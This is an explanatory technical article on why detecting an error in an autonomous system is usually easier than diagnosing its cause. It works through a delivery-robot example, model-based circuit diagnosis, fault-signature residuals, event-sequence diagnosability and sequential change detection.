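# Error detection and error diagnosis in autonomous agents: why noticing that something is wrong is easier than finding the cause

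## What it means to detect an error and to diagnose one

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Supervising such a system involves both error detection and error diagnosis. Error detection means deciding that something is wrong, without saying what. Error diagnosis means finding which part and which step caused the error, and why. Computer engineers have treated these as separate techniques since at least the 1960s, and control engineers still do. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2026) lists "event and fault detection" and "fault isolation and root cause analysis" as separate keywords for its 2027 conference on the subject. This separation does not show which task is harder.

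### A robot that falls short

A delivery robot in a hospital corridor sends its motors a command that should move it one metre forward on a level floor. It then matches its camera image against a stored map and calculates that it moved 0.6 metres. The difference between a model's prediction and the sensors' measurement, here 0.4 metres, is called the residual.

At least four causes could produce the same 0.4-metre residual. A wheel may have slipped on a wet patch. The floor may slope upwards, so that the same motor effort moved the robot a shorter distance. The camera may be out of calibration, in which case the robot may have covered the whole metre and only the measurement is wrong. Or somebody may have moved the cabinet that the software uses as a landmark, making the map wrong.

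No robot matches its predictions to the millimetre, so designers set a threshold, and the software raises an alarm when the residual exceeds it. A threshold of 0.2 metres would catch this shortfall. Lowering it to 0.02 metres would catch smaller slips, but every uneven tile would then set off a false alarm, an alert when nothing is wrong. Raising it to 0.5 metres would prevent those false alarms but result in a miss, because the software would not report the present error.

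Working robots use similar arithmetic. *Improved Planetary Rover Inertial Navigation and Wheel Odometry Performance* (2019) describes a rover that compares wheel odometry, which estimates motion from wheel turns, with an estimate that uses inertial sensors. One test scales the residual by its expected uncertainty and compares the result with a threshold. Another computes a slip ratio, i = 1 − v/(rω), where v is the forward speed from inertial navigation, r the wheel radius and ω the wheel's turning rate. An absolute value above 0.3 counts as significant. If the delivery robot's wheels had turned far enough to cover a full metre, its slip ratio would be 1 − 0.6/1 = 0.4, which is significant by this test.

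The name "slip ratio" implies a diagnosis, wheel slip, that the formula cannot justify, because a wrong value for the wheel radius or drift in the inertial sensor changes i just as a slippery floor does. *Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Maneuvers in Differential-Drive Mobile Robots* (2026), in its review of earlier work on wheel odometry, stresses the need to separate calibration and measurement uncertainty from real differences between wheel motion and body motion. Getting closer to a cause tends to take more data than raising the alarm, which needed only one number and a cut-off. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) examines how the mismatch between wheel speed and body speed relates to measured friction on five surfaces. It uses both the size and the timing of the mismatch, and tracks the robot's body with a motion-capture system.

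### Who watches, and what happens after the alarm

The primary system makes the decisions and acts; here it is the software that plans the robot's route and drives its motors. A monitor is a separate process or person that watches the primary system and can warn or intervene. In the hospital, it might be a short program that reads the residual after every metre, or a technician watching a video feed. Once the monitor raises the alarm, the robot can carry out a fallback, a simple, pre-planned safe action such as stopping where it is. The alternative is a takeover, in which control passes from the automated system to a person, who might steer the robot remotely.

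The engineering traditions differ most on the term "fault". IFAC's *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management* defines it as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system itself. A sloping floor would not qualify; it fits better under the glossary's "disturbance", an unknown and uncontrolled input. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a fault more widely as "the adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error" and allows for causes outside the system. Autonomous systems need the wider sense because so much of their trouble comes from their surroundings. Here, a fault is therefore the underlying defect or changed condition that produces an error. When a changed condition invalidates the assumptions behind a system's predictions, the system is in an unexpected context. An example is a robot on a ramp whose motion model assumes a level floor.

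### Levels of diagnosis

"What caused it?" can have several correct answers at once. Suppose the wheel did slip.

| Level | Question | A correct answer for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Which part is at fault? | The left drive wheel lost its grip |
| Step | Which action or decision led to the failure? | The route planner chose the corridor that cleaners had just mopped |
| Mechanism | How did the fault produce the error? | A film of water lowered the friction, so the wheel turned without carrying the robot along |
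| Origin | Why was the fault there at all? | Nobody sends the cleaning schedule to the people who maintain the robot's map |

When a system logs its actions, the step at fault can be defined more precisely as the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have prevented the failure. For the robot, this is the choice of route, which may come minutes before any residual appears. A monitor can therefore raise an alarm at the right moment but point to the wrong step in the log.

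Avižienis and colleagues saw that the search for causes has no natural end. Asking why a component failed leads to asking why programmers make mistakes or why integrated circuits fail, and they use the concept of "fault" to stop the regress. Where it stops depends on who is asking, so a maintenance engineer, a repair shop, a developer and a semiconductor physicist may each name a different cause for one error and all be right. IFAC's definitions stop short of a fault's origins. In its terms, fault isolation determines the kind, location and time of a fault, fault identification determines its size and how it changes over time, and fault diagnosis includes both.

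Control theory mostly deals with identifying the faulty component, experiments on AI agents mostly test for identifying the step where the error occurred, and accident investigators try to find its origin. A success rate at one of these levels therefore cannot be used as an estimate for another. For example, a mechanic with a spare wheel only needs to know that the wheel is the faulty component, but replacing it will not help much if a wet corridor caused the problem and the corridor is wet again tomorrow.

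### The claim

For a given system, error and set of observations, it is usually easier to detect that something is wrong than to find the cause. Detection may need fewer measurements, less time, or less prior knowledge of how the system can fail.

Detection is easier because it compares an observation with a single expectation, which a model of normal behaviour can supply. Diagnosis has to choose among possible causes, so it needs some idea of what each would look like, and observations that differ depending on the cause. Faults are isolable when the available observations can tell them apart. A counter on the robot's wheels would make slip and slope isolable, because a slipping wheel turns through the full metre and a wheel slowed by a slope turns less. But a reading of a full metre would still leave slip, a bad camera and a wrong map as possible causes.

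Part of the claim that diagnosis is harder than detection is nearly true by definition. Anyone who establishes that the left wheel slipped has also established that something went wrong, and in IFAC's glossary, diagnosis "follows fault detection". Evidence is needed to determine how large the gap in difficulty is, and whether it remains when someone has already said that there is an error to find. If a part has its own sensor and only one way to fail, there is no gap, because the alarm also identifies the fault.

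Detection can still be hard. NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity checked their wheel-based position estimates on Mars against visual odometry, which works out the rover's motion by tracking terrain features between pairs of stereo images. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies report in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers* that a single tracking step could take up to three minutes on the rovers' 20 MHz processor. The checks cut the effective driving speed by a factor of about ten, and the drivers did not use them on every step. When the software tracked too few features or an internal consistency check failed, it kept the initial estimate, which normally came from the wheels and inertial sensors, and had no independent estimate to compare it with on that step. It can also be hard to work out what motion to expect. A model of slip on sand, built from tests on Earth, worked well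 in the sandy crater where Opportunity landed, but slip was extremely hard to predict on mixtures of rock and loose soil.

The main exception to the claim is the silent failure, an error that produces no visible sign that anything is wrong. Take the camera away from the delivery robot and leave it only the wheel counter. The wheel spins on the wet floor, the counter registers one metre, the prediction was one metre, and the residual is zero. The robot is 0.4 metres short of the position in its memory. A passing nurse could name the cause at a glance, but no alarm has given anyone a reason to look. Here detection is the bottleneck and diagnosis would be cheap. (The vocabulary is a trap. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all. Their terms for the unnoticed kind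 are "unsignaled failure" and, before the error reaches the user, "latent error".)

Machine learning systems can easily fail silently. Kumar's (2016) profile for the Future of Life Institute, *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, describes tests in which Dietterich's team gave classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) examples from categories absent from their training. As the training data grew, one common method assigned the novel examples to familiar categories with great confidence. The team saw a similar effect in a neural network trained on a standard set of small images and then shown pictures from a computer game. The cause was simply that the inputs came from outside the training categories, but nothing in the output indicated this. Experiments that score detection and diagnosis on the same errors can measure how often AI systems fail in this way.

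### The idea in artificial intelligence

In discussing software errors, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015), in *Rise of Concerns about AI*, asked how an AI system could keep behaving well in situations that nobody had foreseen. They wrote that this may require a self-monitoring architecture, in which a meta-level process continually observes the system's actions, checks that they are consistent with the designer's core intentions, and "intervenes or alerts" if it identifies problems.

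The short passage, in a three-page opinion article, points to existing research on real-time verification but doesn't offer a design. The meta-level process doesn't have to find the cause, because detecting the error is enough to trigger the intervention. The delivery robot's monitor only compares two distances, whereas this process would have to compare behavior with the designers' intentions, which designers seldom write down in a form that a program can check.

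Dietterich and Horvitz were also wary of alerts. They list rapid shifts of control between people and machines as a separate risk, and they mention airline accidents linked to misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots. A person who has not been paying close attention lacks a detailed picture of the situation and can decide badly. If an alert comes without a diagnosis, that person has to find the cause, often with little time. They suggest that the AI system anticipate when a person will have to take control and supply the critical information, which requires some of the diagnostic work that error detection alone does not.

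Dietterich's own research took up a narrower problem, how to handle objects that belong to none of the categories a classifier was trained on. A conventional classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will assign any object to one of the thousand. In the scheme that Kumar describes, an algorithm gives each object an anomaly score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The system then takes a predetermined safety action without having to identify the object. A self-driving car, for example, might slow down and pull over.

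The threshold is hard to set because nobody can collect labelled examples of every unknown thing. *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018) offers a partial solution with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, meaning one that holds with high probability. The method uses labelled examples of the known categories, an unlabelled sample that contains some unknown objects, and an estimate of the unknowns' share of that sample. If the estimate is not too low, the resulting threshold catches a chosen fraction of the unknowns, say 99%, with high probability. Even though the method only detects unknowns and does not diagnose them, its guarantee assumes that they come from a well-defined distribution, and the paper has no way to ensure that the estimated share is high enough. When a single miss would be a serious threat, the only options it offers are to collect more data or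 accept more false alarms.

Acting on an error before its cause is known is an established practice. Avižienis and colleagues separate error handling, which removes the error from the system's state, from fault handling, which stops the fault from acting again. A computer can return to a saved earlier state as soon as it detects an error, without identifying the cause, whereas fault handling begins with diagnosis. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to robots and vehicles through general rules such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". This rule means reducing speed on a motorway, but it can mean stopping immediately on a factory floor. The paper also suggests probing, in which a vehicle nudges an unknown object to learn whether it is only an empty box. Probing is diagnosis by experiment, and it may require sensors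 and actuators that the ordinary job does not.

Any such rule can fail because the safe action may depend on the cause. Dietterich advises in Kumar that removing energy from a system is generally a good idea, but stopping is not always right. If the unidentified object is a blanket of snow on an icy day, whether to brake depends on the road and on whether the cars behind can stop in time. For the delivery robot, halting is harmless if the map is wrong, but if the wheels are slipping on a wet ramp, the robot may slide whether or not its motors are running. A monitor that has only the residual cannot distinguish the two cases.

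### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof can show that the gap between detection and diagnosis is unavoidable under stated assumptions, because no method could identify the cause from the observations that raised the alarm. It cannot show how often real systems meet those assumptions. Prototypes show that people can build a monitor that acts on detection alone, and what resources it needs to run. Experiments with AI systems or with human drivers and operators can measure the size of the gap, though experimenters choose the tasks and often plant the errors themselves. Investigations of accidents and incidents show the consequences of the gap. But investigators may have months and full records where a driver had seconds, and they study events that went badly enough to prompt an inquiry, so they seldom see errors that a fallback caught in time.

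## Logic and control theory: why one failed prediction fits many causes

Two research communities, one in artificial intelligence and one in automatic control, have worked out what a failed prediction proves about its cause. The first uses logic and the second uses residuals. Cordier, Dague and colleagues describe the two communities as distinct and parallel in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*. Both found that a single wrong output usually fits several faults, and both can state when it does not.

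### Five parts and one wrong number

A standard example in the logical tradition is a circuit of three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2). Its inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3.

| Part | What it computes | Value if every part works |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | X = A × C | 6 |
| M2 | Y = B × D | 6 |
| M3 | Z = C × E | 6 |
| A1 | F = X + Y | 12 |
| A2 | G = Y + Z | 12 |

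An engineer measures the two outputs and finds F = 10 and G = 12. X, Y and Z are on wires inside the circuit, and nobody has measured them yet. Detecting the error takes three multiplications, two additions and a comparison, which show that F should be 12 but is 10. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) uses this circuit to demonstrate a program called the General Diagnostic Engine, and *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) works through the same circuit.

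If M1, M2 and A1 had all worked, F would have been 12, as predicted. It was not, so at least one of them is broken. A set of parts that cannot all be working is called a conflict, and the conflict here is {A1, M1, M2}.

The correct value of G does not completely rule out a fault in M2, which feeds both adders. If A1 and M1 work, X is 6, and since F is 10, Y must be 4. If M3 works as well, Z is 6, and a working A2 would add 4 and 6 to give 10. But G is 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be working. This makes {A1, A2, M1, M3} another conflict, which the engineer finds only by combining the wrong output with the right one.

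Any explanation has to include at least one broken part from each conflict. A1 and M1 belong to both conflicts, so a fault in either one is enough to explain the outputs. M2 belongs only to {A1, M1, M2}, so it must be paired with a fault in A2 or M3 from the other conflict. For example, M2 might output 4 instead of 6 while A2 adds 2 too many, which makes F wrong but leaves G at its expected value. That gives four minimal explanations, which Reiter calls diagnoses: {A1}, {M1}, {A2, M2} and {M2, M3}. At most one of them names exactly the parts that are broken.

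Each of the five parts may be working or broken, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. F = 10 rules out the four in which A1, M1 and M2 all work, whether or not A2 and M3 work. G = 12 rules out one more, in which only M2 is broken. The other 27 combinations remain possible.

That count makes the alarm look less informative than it is, because the combinations are not equally likely. If each part fails independently with a probability of 1%, as De Kleer and Williams assume, then after the two measurements there is a 0.478 probability that only A1 has failed and the same probability that only M1 has. The other 25 combinations have a total probability of about 0.04. The engineer can be fairly confident that the fault is in one of these two parts, but has no reason to suspect the adder more than the multiplier.

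### How much computing each task takes

Reiter puts the difference between the two tasks into a few symbols. Let SD be the system description (how the parts behave when they work, and how they connect), let OBS be the observations, and let AB(c) mean that component c is abnormal. Detecting an error means finding that

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) for every component c}

is inconsistent. In words, the observations cannot be true if every part works. That is one test. A diagnosis is a minimal set Δ of components such that

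SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) for every component c outside Δ}

is consistent, so that the contradiction disappears once the engineer stops assuming that the parts in Δ work. Finding every such Δ means repeating the test with different parts under suspicion.

Reiter proves that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would mean it was no longer a hitting set. His algorithm builds these sets by calling a theorem prover, a program that checks consistency and returns a conflict if it finds one. He tries it on a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits, with both outputs wrong. The first call shows that something is broken. Finding all three diagnoses takes five calls, or six if the prover first returns a less helpful conflict.

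Finding just one diagnosis is easy. An engineer can start by suspecting every part, then clear the parts one at a time, restoring suspicion whenever clearing a part would make the observations impossible. In the multiplier circuit, going through the parts in the order A1, A2, M1, M2, M3 gives the diagnosis {M2, M3}, while leaving A1 until last gives {A1}. The evidence is the same both times, so the diagnosis depends on the order in which the engineer considers the parts.

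A better policy is to look for the diagnosis with the fewest broken parts, which is the most probable one if all parts fail independently, rarely and equally often. But finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is sure to stay fast as the number of parts and conflicts grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Listing every diagnosis can take even longer because, as Siddiqi and Huang point out, the number of diagnoses can be exponential in the number of components. Suppose there are twenty pairs of parts, each pair with its own output, and all twenty outputs are wrong. Twenty comparisons detect the trouble, but there are 2²⁰ minimal diagnoses, a little over a million, one for each way of blaming one part in every pair. These diagnoses are easy to summarise because the pairs are unrelated, but there may be no such shortcut where conflicts overlap.

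These are worst cases. De Kleer and Williams argue that one, two or three broken parts usually explain the symptoms, so in practice the work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of potential faults. An engineer who assumes a single fault has hardly any work to do, because the only suspects are then the parts that belong to every conflict, here A1 and M1.

Detection can also require a lot of computation. It takes little in this circuit because the engineer knows all five inputs and a program only has to run the arithmetic forwards. If some inputs of a logic circuit are hidden, the program has to determine whether any setting of them could explain the outputs. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete and so hard in much the same sense as finding a smallest hitting set. Reiter notes that for systems that need full first-order logic, no procedure can decide consistency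 in every case, so a detector built on such a description may never reach an answer. Diagnosis is then difficult too, because it repeats the same test many times.

### What engineers know about failure

Researchers disagree about how much a diagnostic program needs to know about the ways parts fail. Zaytoon and Lafortune (2013), in *Overview of fault diagnosis methods for Discrete Event Systems*, write that detection usually requires a model of normal behaviour, while isolating the fault also requires a model of faulty behaviour. De Kleer and Williams argue that explicit fault models are unnecessary, and they found the four diagnoses without any.

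The two positions can be reconciled. A program with no fault models can list suspects but can rarely rule one out, because a part that may fail in any way may be broken and still give the right output on a particular test. Suppose engineers add a fault model in which a broken multiplier always outputs 0. If A1 works, F can then only be 12, 6 or 0. F is 10, so A1 must be broken. The fault model reduces the four diagnoses to one, which the measurements alone could not do. But if the model is wrong and M2 has in fact failed by outputting 4, the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that A1 is broken.

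The actual fault may also be missing from the list of suspects. Reiter concedes that his theory cannot handle bridge faults, which are unwanted connections between neighbouring wires, because it requires the components that might fail to be listed in advance. If a bridge fault pulled F down to 10, the alarm would be correct, but the algorithm would still return A1, M1 and the two pairs, because it can only return combinations of listed components.

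An unexpected context raises the same problem. When the delivery robot drives up a ramp, its model is wrong even though all its parts work. De Kleer and Williams begin by distinguishing troubleshooting, in which engineers presume that the model is right and the device is at fault, from theory formation, in which scientists presume the reverse. Their method can cover both cases because it works on any kind of assumption, so "the floor is level" could go on the list next to "the left wheel works". But somebody has to think of adding that assumption, whereas the alarm works even for causes that nobody foresaw.

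### Choosing the next measurement

Rodler, Schmid and Schekotihin (2017) write that there is usually too little information after a malfunction to pinpoint the real cause, so the diagnostic program has to request more measurements. This process is called sequential diagnosis, and de Kleer and Williams supplied a rule for choosing what to measure next.

The rule uses entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the remaining explanations:

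H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of explanation i. If only A1 and M1 were in play, at even odds, the entropy would be one bit, the equivalent of one unanswered yes-or-no question. Before measuring a wire, the program works out how likely each reading is and what the entropy would be afterwards, and it picks the wire with the lowest expected entropy. It looks only one measurement ahead, because planning the best whole sequence would take far too much computing.

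Once F and G are known, the wires left to measure are X, Y and Z. Measuring X would separate the two leading suspects, because X must be 4 if only M1 is broken and 6 if only A1 is broken. Measuring Y would not help, because Y should be 6 in either case. De Kleer and Williams give each wire a score, where 1 means that a reading is expected to provide no information and lower is better. X scores 0.28, Y 0.94 and Z 0.97.

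In the worked example, the parts actually broken are M2, whose product is 2 too low, and A2, whose sum is 2 too high.

| Wire measured | Reading | Leading explanation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | Nothing is broken | 0.951 |
| F | 10 | A1 alone, M1 alone or M2 alone | 0.323 each |
| G | 12 | A1 alone or M1 alone | 0.478 each |
| X | 6 | A1 alone | 0.942 |
| Y | 4 | M2 with A2, or M2 with M3 | equal |
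| Z | 6 | M2 with A2 | 0.970 |

After the third reading, the program assigns a 94% probability to the wrong answer. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop once an explanation's probability approaches a threshold such as 0.9, or a higher one if a misdiagnosis would have serious consequences. A technician who stopped at 0.9 here would have replaced a working adder. Measuring Y earlier would have shown immediately that M2 was broken. Postponing that measurement was still reasonable because two faults that cancel each other are rare, but a rule based on probabilities will sometimes fail. Even after the engineer has measured every wire, eight combinations of working and broken components remain possible, because A1, M1 and M3 could each be broken in a way that these inputs do not reveal.

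The same pair of faults would cause a silent failure if a monitor checked only G. The monitor would read 12, as predicted, and raise no alarm, although two of the five parts were broken. In Reiter's theory, when the observations agree with the prediction, the only diagnosis is the empty set.

More measurements do not always shorten the list of minimal diagnoses. Reiter considers a case where Y, measured immediately after F and G, is 5. This rules out all four existing diagnoses, but four new ones replace them, each with three broken parts: M2, either A1 or M1, and either A2 or M3. The measurement still narrows the possibilities, leaving only 9 of the 32 combinations of working and broken parts, all with M2 broken. Reiter proves that when every existing diagnosis predicts a test's result, any new diagnosis the test creates must contain an old one whose prediction was wrong. Such a test therefore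 cannot add single-fault diagnoses, which is why divide and conquer works when only one part has failed.

Even when an engineer can measure anywhere, locating a fault can take many more measurements than detecting it. De Kleer and Williams give the example of four inverters (parts that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1) in a row. Before any sign of a fault, the best place to measure is the far end, where a fault in any of the four could show up. Once the far end gives a wrong reading, the best place is the middle. Each further reading halves the stretch under suspicion, so in a chain of 1,000 inverters with one fault that shows at the end, it takes one reading to detect the fault and about ten more to locate it. Measuring directly after the first inverter could both detect and locate a fault in a single reading, but only a fault in that inverter. A designer with one sensor to place therefore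 has to trade the number of faults it can detect against how precisely it can locate them.

### Residuals and fault signatures

Control engineers usually ask the question earlier, before anything has broken: which faults could these sensors ever tell apart? A good residual has to meet two conditions, which Sheikhi, Gleizer and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis in Dynamical Systems*, state for a residual r that depends on the fault f, the noise w, the disturbance d and the control input u:

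- r(0, 0, d, u) = 0 at all times, for every d and u. Without a fault or noise, the residual stays at zero whatever the disturbance and the commands.
- r(f, 0, d, u) is not zero at all times, for any d and u. A fault moves the residual even while a disturbance is present.

A fault is detectable if it moves at least one residual. Two faults are isolable only if they move the residuals differently.

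The multiplier circuit can serve again. Take three residuals:

- r₁ = F − (A × C + B × D)
- r₂ = G − (B × D + C × E)
- r₃ = X − A × C

In the fault-signature table below, a 1 means that a fault in the part changes the residual, and a 0 means that it does not.

| Broken part | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With r₁ alone, the three rows are identical, so the residual detects all three faults but cannot isolate any of them. Adding r₂ distinguishes M2, because M2 also feeds the second output. A1 and M1 still share the pattern 1, 0, so an engineer who has only the two outputs cannot tell them apart. Adding r₃ separates them but requires a sensor on an internal wire.

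The number of residuals needed to tell faults apart can grow slowly with the number of faults. If faults occur one at a time and each residual either raises an alarm or doesn't, k residuals have 2ᵏ − 1 possible alarm patterns. Telling a hundred faults apart therefore takes at least seven residuals, while one might be enough to detect them. It is difficult to find seven that respond to the right faults. *Model Based Diagnosis of Technical Processes* (Nyberg and Frisk, 2020) describes the simplest case, which needs only one extra instrument. Two sensors that measure the same quantity reveal a fault when they disagree, but it may be hard to tell which is wrong. A third sensor can resolve this if only one of the three is faulty.

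Sometimes no residual can separate two faults. Sheikhi and colleagues give the small example y′ + y = u. This equation could describe a heated tank, where y is the water's temperature above that of the room, y′ is its rate of change and u is the heating power that the controller commands, in suitable units. The natural residual is r = y′ + y − u. If the heater delivers an extra amount f, then r = f. If instead the thermometer reads too high by an amount s, then r = s′ + s. A heater error of f = s′ + s would therefore produce exactly the same residual at every moment as the thermometer error s. A better filter would not help, because the controller has only one equation linking the two signals it can observe.

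Outside knowledge or another instrument can distinguish a thermometer fault from a heater fault. When a thermometer suddenly develops a constant offset, s′ spikes briefly. An engineer who knows that thermometers fail this way and heaters do not could use the spike to tell the two faults apart, although noise means that it may take much more data to be sure. A second thermometer would distinguish them without that knowledge.

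Extra data help only if they supply a new relation. *Fault Detection and Isolation in Linear Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Networks* (Nagel, Galeazzi and colleagues, 2018) studies groups of machines that coordinate their movements over a network. It concludes that, for linear systems, sharing information through the cooperative control law does not improve the detection or isolation of faults in any one machine. Measurements that the machines take relative to each other do improve both, as long as information can travel from any machine to any other.

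Engineers can also change a system's inputs so that different possible causes produce different outputs, which Sheikhi and colleagues call active fault diagnosis. The vehicle that nudges an unknown box does something similar. This method is most useful when a fault looks much like an ordinary disturbance, but computing the best input is often intractable.

Residuals and conflicts are closely related. In the multiplier circuit, the difference between the two outputs, F − G, should equal A × C − C × E, which is 0, but it is −2. M2's product cancels out, so this residual depends on A1, A2, M1 and M3, the same four parts as the conflict that the logicians derived by reasoning backwards from F. *Conflicts Versus Analytical Redundancy Relations* proves that the two approaches match in general and gives the necessary and sufficient conditions.

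In the worked run, r₁ is −2 and r₂ and r₃ are both 0. The only matching row in the signature table is A1, but the broken parts are M2 and A2, whose errors cancel in r₂. Reading the table this way assumes that a zero residual means the parts it depends on are working, which is safe only if faults never hide each other. De Kleer and Williams do not make this assumption, so their program does not rule out any part when a prediction and a measurement agree. It takes longer to reach a diagnosis, but it never eliminates the true explanation.

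Detecting a fault is sometimes enough to diagnose it. Nyberg and Frisk describe a battery, a switch and a lamp, with three possible faults: the switch may stick open, it may stick closed, or the lamp may break. If the switch should be closed and the lamp is dark, there are four explanations, counting double faults. If the switch should be open and the lamp is lit, the only explanation is that the switch has stuck closed. But that same fault cannot be detected while the switch is supposed to be closed, because the lamp lights as it should. Whether detection or diagnosis is harder can therefore depend on the position the switch is supposed to be in.

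### Faults in a sequence of events

Some systems are easier to describe as a sequence of events, such as a valve opening, a part arriving or a program sending a request, than as a stream of measurements. A fault in such a system is an event that no sensor reports. It may become apparent only through later events, so engineers want to know whether those events will always reveal it, and how soon.

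Zaytoon and Lafortune present the definition of diagnosability that Sampath and colleagues gave in 1995. A fault is diagnosable if, after it occurs, an observer can be certain of it within a finite number of further observable events. This means that once the system has run for long enough after any sequence ending in the fault, every other sequence that would have produced the same record must also contain the fault. The fault is n-diagnosable if n further observable events are always enough.

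Their example is an automaton, a diagram of states and the lettered events that lead from one state to another. It can be pictured as a robot arm that starts up (event c), then repeatedly picks up a part (a) and puts it down (b). At some point the gripper may wear out, and no sensor reports this. A healthy gripper always alternates between picking up and putting down. A worn gripper may also alternate, but it can drop a part and pick up again, which produces two pick-ups in a row.

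An observer with this model can keep a list of the states that fit the record so far, labelling each N if the system could have reached it without the fault and F if the fault must have occurred. Sampath and colleagues called the resulting machine a diagnoser.

| Record so far | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| c | Healthy or worn |
| c, a | Healthy or worn |
| c, a, b | Healthy or worn |
| c, a, b, a, a | Certainly worn |

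Two pick-ups in a row prove the fault. But the worn gripper may never drop a part, and if it keeps alternating, the diagnoser cycles through the same two uncertain states forever. Sampath and colleagues proved that a system that never halts is diagnosable exactly when its diagnoser has no cycle of this kind, meaning a loop of uncertain states that the system could follow forever either with the fault or without it. Engineers can check a design this way before building it, although the diagnoser may be exponentially larger than the automaton it comes from.

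The worn gripper that never drops anything illustrates a failure of detection. Diagnosis alone can fail if there is a second hidden fault, such as a tilted tray that lets parts slide off, so that the arm has to pick them up again. Suppose either fault always causes a double pick-up within ten events, so an observer always learns by then that something is wrong. If both faults can produce the same sequences from then on, the observer cannot tell from a record of any length whether to replace the gripper or straighten the tray. The system is not fully diagnosable, because that requires the observer to identify each type of fault within a finite delay. A sensor that reports the tray's angle would make it diagnosable.

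## Statistical theory: why telling causes apart takes more data

The multiplier circuit gave exact readings, so one wrong output was enough to show that it had a fault. Sensors on a working machine are noisy, so a single odd reading is weak evidence of a fault. Statisticians therefore ask how many readings a monitor needs to detect a fault, and how many it needs to identify it.

### How evidence accumulates

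Suppose the delivery robot's software records a residual after every metre, scaled so that ordinary noise has a variance of 1. When nothing is wrong, the residuals average 0. A worn tyre has a smaller radius than the software assumes, so the robot consistently travels less far than expected and the average rises to 1. A single reading can't show whether the tyre is worn, because about one reading in six is above 1 even when nothing is wrong.

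The evidence in a reading x is its log-likelihood ratio,

Z = ln [f₁(x) / f₀(x)]

where f₁ is the probability density of the readings with a worn tyre and f₀ is their density with a sound one. Here Z works out as x − 0.5, so a reading of 1.3 adds 0.8 and a reading of 0.1 takes away 0.4. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running total W that never falls below zero:

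Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold. Without the floor at zero, a month of fault-free driving would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a new fault would have to cancel before the alarm could go off.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay before detection. *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) describes this trade-off as the essence of the problem. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main results for independent readings with known distributions. Lorden showed in 1971 that with a threshold of ln γ, the average run before a false alarm is at least γ readings. The worst-case average delay is then about ln γ / I, where I is the average of Z once the fault is present. No other rule with the same limit on false alarms does better as γ grows.

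For the robot, I is 0.5. If its owners accept one false alarm per 10,000 metres, the threshold is ln 10,000 = 9.21 and the delay is about 9.21/0.5, or 18 metres. Raising γ to a million lengthens the delay only to about 28 metres, because the delay depends on the logarithm. (How many of the alarms will be genuine also depends on how often tyres wear out.)

The quantity I is an example of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is

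D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous readings. In words, it is the average evidence per reading in favour of P over Q when P is the true distribution. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For two normal distributions with variance 1, it equals half the squared difference between their means.

### What it costs to name the fault

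Suppose the tyre can also go soft, which reduces its effective radius slightly more than wear does and raises the average residual to 1.2. The divergence from normal operation is 0.5 for the worn tyre (fault A) and 0.72 for the soft tyre (fault B), but the divergence between the two faults is only 0.02.

Nikiforov, in *Optimal Sequential Change Detection and Isolation*, restates a result from 1995 about monitors that must raise an alarm and name the fault at the same moment. The shortest achievable worst-case delay is approximately

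ln γ / ρ*

where ρ* is the smallest divergence between any fault and any of its rivals, counting normal operation as a rival. The result assumes independent readings, one abrupt and lasting change at an unknown time, and a finite list of faults with known distributions. "Worst-case" covers the time of the change, the readings before it and the choice of fault. The parameter γ sets a minimum for two averages, the run before a false alarm of any given type and the run before a wrong diagnosis of any given type. The formula becomes accurate as γ grows.

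With γ = 10,000, the delay in telling the two faults apart is 9.21/0.02, or about 460 metres, compared with 18 metres for detecting a worn tyre. The difference between the two faults is a fifth of the difference between fault A and normal, and the divergence depends on the square of the difference, so the delay is 25 times as long. The faults in this example were chosen to be similar, and moving fault B shows how much of the delay is due to that similarity.

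| Average residual under fault B | Divergence between A and B | Smallest divergence, ρ* | Metres needed to name the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 460 |
| 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 74 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 18 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.5 | 18 |

In the last two rows, naming the fault takes no longer than detecting fault A, to the accuracy of the formula.

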